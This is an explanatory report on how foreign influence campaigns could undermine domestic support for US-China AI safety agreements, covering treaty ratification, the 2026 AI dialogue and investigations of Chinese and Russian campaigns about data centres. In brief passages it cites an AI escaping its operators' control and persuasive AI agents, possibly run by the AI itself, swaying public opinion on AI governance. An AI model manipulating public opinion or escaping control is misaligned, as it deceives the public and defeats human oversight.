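# Foreign influence campaigns as an obstacle to international AI safety agreements

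## How public opinion at home decides the fate of an international agreement

An international AI safety agreement is an arrangement between governments to limit or jointly supervise the building and use of advanced AI. Governments have begun to discuss such agreements because some dangers, such as an AI system escaping its operators' control, can spread across borders, and because each government is reluctant to restrict its own developers while a rival's continue. Negotiators can write the text in private, but whether it lasts depends mainly on the legislators who vote on it and the voters who choose the next government. An agreement has a domestic consensus behind it when support among voters, parties and officials is broad enough to get it approved and keep it in force. A foreign state that opposes the agreement can try to break that consensus.

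### What counts as an influence campaign

An influence campaign is an organised effort by a state, or by people working for it, to change opinion or policy in another country. The term excludes foreigners who speak for themselves, such as a British columnist who attacks American AI policy or ten thousand Indians who do the same on social media. It also excludes espionage, whose purpose is to obtain secrets, although an intelligence service that steals a negotiating paper may later leak it as part of a campaign to embarrass the government that wrote it. Diplomats also try to change policy abroad, and agreements depend on this, but the term excludes their work because they put their requests to the other government under their own names.

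Foreign influence campaigns can be covert or overt. A covert campaign hides who is behind its message, while an overt one, such as state media or open lobbying, does not. For lobbyists, American law makes this distinction through the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people who do political work for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department. A registered lobbyist may argue a foreign government's case in Congress, but a lobbyist who does so while concealing the client is working covertly.

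When a state newspaper prints an editorial against an AI treaty, the message is overt because any reader can find out who owns the paper. A single editorial is just a government's opinion. It becomes part of an influence campaign if the state plans it together with other messages to change public opinion abroad.

Now suppose that an American video-maker with half a million followers attacks the same treaty and takes money for it from a firm that works for a foreign government, without mentioning the payment or the government. The video-maker is a real person who may believe every word and may not know where the money originated. The message is still covert because the sponsor is hidden. If the firm were paying for its own commercial reasons, the same video would be undisclosed advertising, not part of an influence campaign. Calling it an influence campaign therefore depends on attribution,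 which means establishing who runs a campaign, with a stated degree of confidence.

An operator in an office abroad may run an account under an invented name and pose as someone who lives near a planned data centre in Ohio. The speaker and sponsor are both false, but the content may be true, because the operator may only repost real neighbours' complaints about electricity bills. This is amplification, which means spreading claims that others already make instead of inventing new ones. Amplification is hard to judge because the neighbours would have complained anyway, and calling their complaints foreign is unfair to them.

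Knowing that a foreign state hides its influence campaign reveals little about what it wants. It may want no limits on AI anywhere, or it may want one-sided restraint, where one country accepts limits while its rivals do not. In the second case, its messages could support AI restrictions (legal limits on building or using advanced AI) in the rival country and criticise any agreement that would bind both. Fear of one-sided restraint is common even without foreign influence. When Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, he warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

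### The two-level game

*Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), by the American political scientist Robert Putnam, is the standard account of how politics at home shapes bargaining abroad. It describes negotiation as a game on two levels. Negotiators bargain with each other, and each must also win approval from constituents at home, including legislators, parties, ministries, interest groups and voters. Putnam called this approval ratification. The word strictly means the formal approval that binds a state to a treaty, but Putnam used it for any decision at home, formal or not, that an agreement needs in order to take effect.

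A country's win-set is all the possible agreements that would gain the necessary majority at home in a yes-or-no vote. The vote has to be yes or no because any change to the text reopens negotiations with the other country. A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

Suppose that countries A and B are negotiating how many visits per year foreign inspectors may make to each side's AI data centres. A's legislature fears cheating and will approve no fewer than 20, while B's leaders fear spying and will accept no more than 30, so any number from 20 to 30 would work. Then an influence campaign persuades enough legislators in A that B is hiding data centres, and they insist on 40. No number now satisfies both countries, so the negotiations fail even though both governments still want a deal.

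A weaker campaign could backfire. If A's floor rises only to 28, the overlap survives, and B has to accept 28 visits when it might otherwise have accepted only 20. Putnam took from the economist Thomas Schelling the point that negotiators constrained at home can win more concessions, because they can truthfully say their legislature will accept nothing less. Stirring up distrust in a rival's legislature therefore suits a state that wants no agreement, but it is risky for a state that wants an agreement on easy terms.

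Foreign pressure can also widen a win-set. Putnam's main case was the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to the world level. In each country a faction already wanted the policy that foreigners demanded, but it was too weak to get that policy adopted without the foreign pressure.

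Putnam also distinguished two ways a government can break a promise. It may decide to cheat, or it may fail to deliver because its constituents refuse, which he called involuntary defection. The other side often cannot tell which has happened, so a lost vote at home can also damage trust in the next negotiation.

### Why 34 senators are enough

The size of a win-set depends as much on the voting rule as on opinion. The US Constitution lets the president ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present agree, so 34 senators can block a treaty when all 100 vote, and 31 can when 90 vote. Since each state has two senators, the 17 least populous states, which hold less than a tenth of the American population, could in principle supply those 34 votes. No real opposition would line up that way, but polls showing a national majority for AI restrictions are not enough to show that the Senate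 would approve a treaty.

This arithmetic can produce Country A's floor of 20 visits. Suppose 55 of its senators would accept any deal with at least 10 visits, 12 would accept only deals with at least 20, and 33 would reject every deal. The table shows the result under the treaty rule and under a simple majority.

| Rule and state of opinion | What A can approve | Overlap with B (30 visits or fewer) |
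|---|---|---|
| Two thirds, opinion as above | 20 or more | 20 to 30 |
| Two thirds, one of the 12 now demands 40 | 40 or more | None |
| Two thirds, one of the 12 turns against any deal | Nothing | None |
| Simple majority, opinion as above | 10 or more | 10 to 30 |
| Simple majority, all 12 now demand 40 | 10 or more | 10 to 30 |

Under the treaty rule, a campaign can block a deal by getting just one of the 12 senators to insist on a demand that B will refuse. Under a simple majority, the deal would pass even if the campaign swayed all 12. The example favors the campaigner because it assumes a very close vote. Senators also listen to party leaders, donors and colleagues, and most voters never think about a treaty. But when a vote is close, a campaign can affect the outcome without changing national opinion much.

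Presidents can avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. An executive agreement needs no Senate vote, but the next president can usually drop it just as easily. Barack Obama concluded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran without submitting it as a treaty, and Donald Trump left it in 2018. Congress can also approve an agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses. The North American Free Trade Agreement passed the Senate in 1993 by 61 votes to 38, five short of what a treaty would have needed. Ordinary laws take the same majorities, but for decades most have in practice needed 60 votes in the Senate, because a minority can hold a bill in debate through the filibuster. A law is harder to undo than an executive agreement because Congress must vote to repeal it. However, it binds only the country that passes it, so an AI law would restrain only one side unless other countries passed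 similar laws.

### Where opinion enters

Public opinion affects an international agreement even before it comes up for approval. Leaders first decide whether an agreement is worth attempting and what their negotiators may offer. If they expect to lose at home, they may never authorize negotiations, and with no lost vote, nobody can point to the cause. Even a signed treaty can stall without a vote. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea reached the US Senate in 1994, and the full chamber has never voted on it.

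Once an agreement is approved, legislators have to fund the inspectors and officials have to enforce the rules against unwilling companies. The public will tolerate less of this if it believes the other side is cheating. Compliance is also a problem outside democracies. Chinese local officials, whose careers have depended on growth, under-reported pollution in the 2010s to protect local industry, and they would be similarly tempted to protect a prized local AI company. Formal approval in China goes through the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which is very unlikely to reject an agreement publicly, so in practice approval depends on party leaders, ministries and large firms. Foreign campaigns aimed at ordinary citizens therefore have much less influence there than in the United States.

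The last stage is withdrawal. Arms-control treaties commonly let a party leave after some months' notice, and American presidents have done so without asking the Senate, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Because one president has in practice been able to leave a treaty that took 67 senators to approve, the consensus behind it has to survive every later election.

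### Where AI agreements stand in December 2026

No treaty limits how the United States or China builds advanced AI. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in 2024, but it does not limit what developers may build. Washington and Beijing have an agreement to talk, an agreement to warn each other of serious incidents, and a spoken understanding about military decisions.

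The United States and China began talks on AI only recently. The Biden administration held one session with China in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a new round in Beijing in May 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That September, during trade talks in the United States, officials held what China's commerce ministry called a first dialogue on AI (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). Because the Geneva session came earlier, "first" can only mean first within the trade channel.

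Xi's state visit to Washington later that month formalized the talks, which the two governments announced in slightly different words. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, and scheduled the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue" and scheduled it "in November 2026". Both announcements included a channel for reporting incidents, but Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what a warning would contain. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) judged that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts in the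 article valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the US-China dialogue on AI, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account of the Chinese state broadcaster, went further in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wanted a shared scale for grading AI risks, rules on which incidents to report and how fast, consequences for a side that fails to report, and a say for more countries.

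Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. He described the scope first as "any military decisions" and then as "major military actions", which are very different thresholds. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged keeping AI under human control but does not mention military decisions. The understanding therefore rests on the American description alone. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

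There is no public sign that the dialogue itself met in November. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's description of the results mentions a session. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still referred to the next round as planned for that month. Officials may have talked alongside the summit without announcing it, or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. Either way, the governments have published no testing standard and no definition of an incident.

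None of this needed a vote in the Senate, and a later president could drop all of it. The obstacle to anything stronger currently lies at the mandate stage. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), and in Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China speaks more favorably of limits but wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance, a position its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI as a way to compete,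 which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together." A foreign campaign against an AI treaty would therefore have no ratification vote to target yet, and could only try to influence whether American leaders want a treaty. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

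## Four views of the danger

Writers on foreign influence and AI policy disagree about the danger. On the erosion view, influence campaigns can weaken the domestic consensus that an agreement needs. On the rival's-gain view, a country uses campaigns to spread the case for restraint among its rivals, so people there who call for slower AI development are helping an adversary. Sceptics hold that the campaigns have little effect in either direction. Critics of the accusations hold that accusing people of foreign influence does more damage than the influence itself. Several writers hold more than one of these views.

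### Campaigns can break the support an agreement needs

Most of the research behind the erosion view concerns elections, and applying it to an AI agreement requires three assumptions: the agreement depends on domestic consensus, as a US treaty does; campaigns can reach and persuade far more people than they used to; and some state wants to use them against the agreement.

The reach of influence campaigns in the 2010s gives the erosion view little support, as its proponents admit. The best-known campaign was run by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company whose staff posed as Americans on social media. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) accept that the agency's 2016 operation on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content. But the agency relied on human staff,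 who cost money, post slowly and can test only a few messages. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI can remove these limits.

They warn of "swarms", groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in different voices, adjust to people's reactions and need little supervision. One operator could run thousands of these accounts. Platforms have usually caught fake accounts because they behaved suspiciously alike, but accounts in a swarm would differ from one another much as real people do.

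A swarm would mainly create a false appearance of agreement. People form opinions partly from what others seem to think, so many accounts posing as unconnected veterans and churchgoers who all distrust a treaty could sway someone whom no single post would persuade. A swarm could also feed each community its own version of events, making it harder for communities to agree. A treaty that needs two thirds of the Senate almost always needs votes from both parties, so dividing the parties could hurt its chances more than a small shift in national opinion would.

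Bodies that monitor foreign campaigns and AI risks share some of this worry. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026), written for a Helsinki centre that serves EU and NATO countries, calls AI a "force multiplier" for disinformation. Hanhijärvi judges that China-linked campaigns can already use Chinese AI to tailor messages to individuals, while Russia-linked campaigns mostly depend on tools from the open market. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that manipulative AI content could erode public trust in information systems. Voters who trust no source would have little reason to believe inspectors who report that the other side is complying.

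Musulan, Xia and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to AI policy itself in *Online Influence Campaigns*. They suggest that highly persuasive AI agents could sway opinion about AI and make its governance "even harder to build popular support for." They had in mind systems well beyond those of January 2025, run by any operator, including the AI itself, so a foreign government is only one case. Schroeder and colleagues also qualify their warning, since they expect the harm mainly where platforms reward coordinated posting and do little to check who is behind it.

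### Calls for restraint serve the adversary

The rival's-gain view rests on the premise that the country that leads in AI will have the advantage in military and economic power. Owen (2026), in *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, writes that if the United States falls behind, even its allies could come to depend on Chinese AI. The view also requires the race to be close enough for a delay to matter. Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, cites a Stanford study from April 2026 in which the best American model led its Chinese rival by only 2.7 per cent.

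The last premise is that Beijing understands this and acts on it. Owen points out that China subsidizes its own data centres while people linked to its Communist Party amplify American opponents of data centres. OpenAI reported in June that covert accounts from China used its models for such posts. On this view, Americans who want to slow AI down are helping China whatever their motives. Rosen says this of Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who proposed a moratorium on new data centres, though he calls their help "unwitting".

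The Bitcoin Policy Institute goes further. It calls a panel that Sanders hosted at the Capitol in April 2026 with two Chinese specialists in AI governance, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, "the culmination of an influence campaign." The blogger Andy Masley, who is "very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role in" the backlash against data centres, replies that the two are obvious guests for any panel on global AI governance. He adds that Sanders's bill would ban exports of advanced computing hardware to countries without equivalent safeguards, including China, which would be an odd result for a Chinese campaign.

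The view does not require the campaigns to succeed. Rosen concedes that the one OpenAI found seems to have had little effect, and Owen expects Chinese propaganda to make American AI development costlier without derailing it. The argument mainly shows who would benefit from American restraint, but a policy can benefit a rival and still be right. The argument is much stronger against one-sided restraint, such as an American moratorium, than against an agreement that would also slow China. To extend it to agreements, its proponents have to show that no agreement would bind China in practice.

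McBride and Thierer (2025) try to show this in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*. Keegan McBride lectures at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Adam Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. They doubt that governments could agree on what a treaty should require. Proposals often ask for AI that is "aligned" with human values, but people disagree about what that means even within one country. They add that limits on AI systems could restrict speech that the US Constitution protects. They also note that China declined to sign even a nonbinding text on responsible military AI.

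McBride and Thierer think that even if governments agreed on terms, they could not check compliance. Nuclear weapons need rare, bulky components that inspectors can look for, and the aim of stopping their spread is clear. Checking AI would require access to models, data and proprietary code, which neither companies nor governments are likely to grant. Training an advanced model is expensive enough today to limit the number of countries to watch, but they expect that to change quickly. They also argue that states cheat when their security is at stake and that authoritarian states would never consider themselves bound, so American limits would let rivals catch up or pull ahead. They welcome dialogue on AI safety and object only to binding constraints.

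Their objection about values is weaker against an agreement on hardware. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes an agreement that would ban training runs above a set amount of computing and monitor large clusters of AI chips, so governments would not need to agree on what good AI behaviour is. He answers the objection about access with the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Governments could also use satellite images, power use and supply records to do some of the checking without full inspections. But Barnett agrees that better algorithms and training spread across small clusters would make such limits harder to enforce, and he doubts that today's leaders would accept the inspections.

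McBride and Thierer also rely on a low estimate of the danger. They wrote in January 2025 that fears about AI and democracy were overblown and that AI was unlikely to create new biological, chemical or nuclear threats. Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that by September 2026 a series of incidents and warnings from researchers had put the risk of self-improving AI at the centre of public debate. An imperfect agreement is more likely to be worth having if that risk is high.

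Their essay never mentions covert campaigns. The foreign pressure they describe is open, and comes from European Union regulations, United Nations proposals and international summits. They think a binding AI agreement would in practice restrain only one side, an objection that doesn't depend on whether foreign states run covert campaigns.

### Campaigns matter little

Sceptics distinguish what a campaign does from what it achieves. Renée DiResta, who used to analyse foreign campaigns at the now-closed Stanford Internet Observatory, writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact." She worked on data from six covert networks that Twitter connected to China and Iran and that targeted the 2022 American elections. Of the 705,864 tweets they posted, 592,333 received no likes.

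Sceptics also argue that domestic causes are enough to explain what is attributed to foreign influence. Masley argues that many Americans of his generation already distrusted large corporations and new energy use. Electricity consumption was flat for years, so this distrust had few targets until data centres arrived. He traces the most popular complaints to American newspapers and social media. In Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), Jim Prosser, a Silicon Valley communications consultant, similarly argues that a Chinese operation is an unlikely explanation for a concern shared by the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of New York. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* called the evidence for a coordinated Chinese campaign thin.

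Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, lists several political obstacles to AI restrictions, and foreign campaigns are not among them. His list covers society's dependence on AI, lobbying by AI companies, states that refuse inspection, weak enforcement and a world with more competing powers. He does expect AI-enabled persuasion to play a part, but from the companies, which might use their own systems to win the public over. He cites a news site with AI-generated articles that an AI company apparently funded to discredit critics.

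Rivalry between states can also hinder an agreement without any covert campaign. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays Reuters reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because the United States would lose its edge over China, and that Scott Bessent stressed staying ahead. Industry money can feed the same rivalry. *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026), published by People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet and an interested party, cites a Wired article to accuse an American group, Build American AI, of secretly paying for messages that stoke fear of China.

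The sceptics judge by the campaigns that investigators have found, but a campaign that worked might have gone unnoticed. Most of their evidence also concerns public opinion, while a treaty can fail because of one or two senators.

### The accusation does more harm than the campaign

Critics of the accusations usually share the sceptics' low estimate of foreign campaigns, but they also argue that the accusations can be used to discredit valid criticism. In July 2026 Alethea, a company that helps clients manage digital risks, reported that Russia, China and Iran were amplifying opposition to American data centres. Andy Lee Roth of Project Censored, a group that criticizes the American press, responds in *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms* (2026) that the findings covered only data centres, but that officials and companies could stretch them to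 dismiss any criticism of AI. People with valid concerns might then stay quiet for fear of being called foreign agents or dupes.

The charge spreads easily because fake accounts amplify sincere people's complaints by repeating them. Schroeder and colleagues, who take the campaigns very seriously, warn that people could falsely accuse real users of being bots to discredit them. President Trump has already described a conspiracy against AI that pleases only China, and Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents*, interprets a September Justice Department warning as a threat to ordinary critics.

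Accusations can also damage relations between governments. Siegel (2026), in *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation*, describes Americans who see a Chinese plot behind calls to slow AI and Chinese commentators who see an American plot behind the same calls. When Amodei proposed an AI slowdown, Beijing called it a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The suspicion had some basis, because he also urged Washington in his essay not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. Siegel cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, who observes that each side can see its own debate as a mix of conflicting opinions but tends to see a single conspiracy in the other's.

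Publicity may reward the campaigners. According to Hanhijärvi, leaked documents show that Russian operators count Western press coverage as a measure of success. A campaign with no audience can gain one when an alarmed politician or newspaper describes it.

The history Siegel recounts also limits the argument, because Ronald Reagan said in 1982 that people who wanted a weaker America were manipulating the nuclear freeze movement, yet five years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that included inspections on each other's territory. Siegel cautions that AI differs from nuclear weapons because private companies own most of it. Some accusations are true, and staying silent about a real campaign does harm too. DiResta warns against using foreign involvement to dismiss genuine opposition, but she still wants platforms to remove fake networks and let outside researchers examine them.

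### Where the views meet

All four views are compatible with accepting that foreign states try to influence the American debate about AI. Rosen and DiResta draw opposite lessons from the campaigns but agree that the operators exploited worries Americans already had. Rosen and Owen also largely agree with the sceptics that the campaigns have achieved little so far. Barnett wants governments to be able to halt AI development, but he accepts the premise that matters most to McBride and Thierer, that a country that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals. He concludes that restraint needs verification, while they conclude that it should not be binding. Distrust between Washington and Beijing worries nearly everyone, including the analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*.

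The erosion view expects a hostile state to attack AI restrictions, while the rival's-gain view expects it to support them, though a state that wants one-sided restraint has reason to do both. The posts about data centres fit the rival's-gain view better, but they concern local building projects, and someone who opposes a data centre in Ohio may have no opinion about a treaty. The two camps can also use the same argument. In Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026), Steve DelBianco of NetChoice, a technology trade association, says that anxiety about AI makes Americans susceptible to disinformation. The erosion view relies on the same mechanism, but he uses it to defend building more data centres.

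### Five questions that divide them

1. Did past campaigns change the fate of agreements? The erosion view needs cases in which an agreement would have survived without the campaign against it, and the rival's-gain view needs cases in which a campaign produced one-sided restraint. Both are hard to prove, because foreign states tend to join disputes that are already close. An agreement that failed after a campaign may have been failing anyway.

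2. Does AI change the size of the effect? A campaign has to reach people and then persuade them. If earlier campaigns failed because almost nobody saw them, more persuasive messages would help only if AI also found them an audience.

3. Can investigators tell campaigns from sincere opinion? With amplification the content is no guide, so the evidence has to come from the accounts, the money and the people behind them. If investigators often fail, the sceptics lose some of their evidence, because successful campaigns could be going unseen. False accusations would also become more likely.

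4. What do accusations do? Exposure might make voters more careful about fake accounts, or it might turn them against sincere advocates who hold the same opinion. Its effect on foreign governments may be different again, since officials in Beijing can read an American accusation as a sign that Washington does not want an agreement.

5. Do defences work at a tolerable cost? Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look constantly for coordinated accounts, but they admit that governments could abuse the rules that require it. The price of a defence also includes the real people it silences by mistake. Sceptics would accept only a low price, while someone who expects swarms to sink a treaty would accept a much higher one.

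## Campaigns found in the American AI debate in 2026

Four organisations published direct evidence in 2026 of foreign efforts to influence the American debate about AI. In May the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which promotes cryptocurrency, traced state media coverage and the funding of activist groups. In June OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, banned two clusters of accounts. Alethea, a risk-management firm, catalogued Russian, Chinese and Iranian messages in July, and the social media platform X announced its own discovery in August. Nearly everything they found concerns data centres, and all four organisations have a stake in the subject.

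### OpenAI's two clusters

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) gives the most detail. It describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs". OpenAI judged that both probably operated from China. The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese. They hid their location because OpenAI does not offer its models in China.

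The Data Center Bandwagon users asked ChatGPT for short comments and images blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. Some wanted comic strips about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. The auction was real, the price had hit its legal ceiling, and a regional newspaper had reported on it. The users told ChatGPT to stress that data centres and AI were pushing up the price and that households would pay. Accounts posing as Americans then posted the results on X, next to links to genuine news stories.

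OpenAI could read what the operators typed into ChatGPT, which outside investigators cannot do. The operators had used it to polish their own work reports, and OpenAI concluded that they were probably the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. One report described a plan for Facebook in which the team would build believable personas around daily life, test which topics drew an audience, buy advertisements and keep backup accounts in case Facebook removed some.

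The same team had other jobs besides data centres. It tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad, and it posed as Chinese immigrants to encourage a former Chinese police officer living in the United States to criticise the country. OpenAI did not name the company or its clients, and nothing it published shows that anyone in Beijing ordered the posts about electricity.

The Tech and Tariffs users produced comments and cartoons that accused the United States of seeking technological dominance. They specified that the cartoons should show President Trump and never Xi Jinping. In other prompts, they used the vocabulary of China's public security system and asked for risk assessments of protests and petitions. One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. OpenAI could not establish which institution the users worked for.

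OpenAI also connected this cluster to X accounts that, starting in late 2025, had falsely claimed that ChatGPT exposed their personal data. For this connection, it had to rely on the accounts' behavior. Some reposted or interacted with each other, and accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were new and had few or no followers. This evidence is weaker than the work reports, and OpenAI calls the connection only likely.

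Neither campaign found much of an audience. OpenAI placed Tech and Tariffs in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, a measure of how far a campaign spreads, and found no "meaningful breakout" for the posts about data centres. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations, told reporters that "the debate existed already", according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*. Axios also reported that OpenAI had apparently not seen a China-linked operation use its models in this debate before.

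OpenAI goes beyond these findings in explaining the motive. It thinks the operators were testing messages that could help Beijing gain an advantage in AI, and it cites as precedent the work of Spamouflage, a long-running network of pro-China fake accounts. In 2022 Spamouflage attacked the mining company Lynas over a rare-earths plant planned in Texas, and it later attacked a Canadian and an American competitor. China dominates the rare-earths industry, and researchers at the time judged that the network wanted to damage China's rivals. The precedent makes a similar motive plausible for AI, but it does not establish what the provincial contractor's clients wanted.

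OpenAI needs data centres, and one of the networks was attacking its reputation, so it has reason to present critics of data centres and of the company as foreign. That makes its admission that the campaigns failed more believable, since it would have gained more from reporting a successful campaign.

### X's 200,000 accounts

In August, X announced that it had found a "bot farm" of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. X objected that the accounts were inauthentic and could manipulate a legitimate debate, but did not call their claims false. It named no operators, gave no figures for likes or views, and did not say what the rest of the accounts were doing.

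Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, searched a Clemson archive of suspended accounts for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in screenshots that X had published. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that he found 90 posts, all from January. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. At least 59 accounts had received no engagement, and Linvill concluded that "no real humans" had seen the posts.

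Some of the posts had already appeared in OpenAI's June report, so the two companies were at least partly describing the same operation, and counting their announcements as separate campaigns would exaggerate the evidence. However, Linvill's search could find only posts that used one hashtag, and most of the 200 accounts have not been publicly examined. DiResta recalls that Twitter used to share data on such networks with outside researchers, and she complains that politicians have already inflated the number of accounts from 200 to 200,000. X's owner, Elon Musk, also has AI businesses that depend on data centres.

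Other researchers found little more. Linvill had said in June that his team "haven't found much", according to *The theory taking the rich by storm*, a report by the American public radio network NPR. He said Chinese state media seemed more interested in promoting China's own data centres. He could not rule out secret payments to influencers, but he saw no need for them when so many Americans were already angry. Such payments would be hard to detect because they leave no fake accounts.

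Graphika, a company that analyses social media, had followed opposition to data centres across several platforms for a year. Its analyst Dina Sadek said it had not yet seen "organized or scaled" foreign campaigns, according to *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*. The two exceptions she named were a network of accounts with AI-generated faces that occasionally mentioned American technology companies, and a group of Facebook pages, often run from Bangladesh, that might exist only to make money. Radio Big Boy's *China-Linked Bot Farm Spread Anti-Data Center Content, X And OpenAI Find* (2026) reports that Graphika found 119 fake accounts on ten platforms that posted about AI and data centres, and linked them to Spamouflage. These may be the network Sadek mentioned, but the station's summary is too short to tell.

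Graphika's *The #Americans - Season 2* (2026), published on 30 October, shows that Spamouflage was still posing as American voters shortly before the midterm elections. Its operators had gained control of an account with more than 200,000 followers, far more than the January accounts had. But most of the engagement still came from other accounts in the network, and Graphika's main findings concern elections and the legitimacy of American democracy, not AI policy.

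### Alethea's catalogue

Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) covers January to June 2026 and includes overt state media. Alethea counted about 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state outlets, or about four a day in total. Some were aimed at Americans. RT, the Russian broadcaster, ran a segment on communities fighting data centres, and China Daily wrote that AI was sending American electricity bills "skyrocketing". About 46 Chinese articles mainly celebrated China's progress and contrasted it with American failure.

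The covert campaigns in the catalogue are fewer and include fabricated news stories. On a site imitating the technology outlet TechCrunch, the Russian operation Storm-1516 published a story warning of a magnitude-7.4 earthquake within 35 days at a data centre under construction in Armenia. A spokesman for Iran's Revolutionary Guards helped spread it. A week later the operation published a second invented story under the name of a real journalist. The project uses chips from the American company Nvidia and symbolises Armenia's turn to the West, which may explain the attack better than any interest in American AI policy.

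Alethea also includes Facebook pages such as "Life in Oklahoma", run anonymously from Bangladesh, which post AI-generated pictures against data centres. 404 Media found hundreds of similar pages and treats them as spam about whatever worries Americans. Nobody has connected them to a government. Their operators hide their location, but if they only want advertising money, the pages are not an influence campaign.

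The catalogue shows that hostile states talk about American data centres and that at least one Russian operation invents stories about a data centre in another country. In its July analysis, Alethea went much further, warning that the messages, if "left unchecked", could lead to "stalled permits" and projects too unpopular to finish. It offers no measurement to support this, and its judgement that some messages were coordinated comes from its own software, which outsiders cannot check. Alethea sells monitoring to companies that fear such campaigns, and the analysis ends by advertising the service. According to Roth, the New York Times nevertheless made the findings its lead story, in an article that also mentioned a warning from Senator Tom Cotton to the acting attorney general.

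### Is repeating true stories an influence campaign?

When Grayson Richards asked Alethea about the missing measurement, the company replied that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact" and that it would be dishonest to suggest otherwise. In *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, Richards (2026) accepts that the posts are real but objects to what Alethea grouped under one heading. Nearly all of the examples repeat or translate work by American journalists and researchers. Pro-Russian accounts reposted heat images of data centres filmed by PBS, the American public broadcaster. Chinese outlets wrote about electricity costs after Reuters, the Brookings Institution and the New York Times had done so, and took reports of construction delays from the Wall Street Journal.

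Richards distinguishes disinformation, which is false and meant to mislead, from malinformation, which is true but shared to cause harm. Richards considers most of Alethea's material barely even malinformation, because nobody altered it or took it out of context. Presenting it beside forged articles makes ordinary international news coverage look like sabotage. Alethea did not dispute this description, but answered that foreign operators often do not invent falsehoods because they do not need to.

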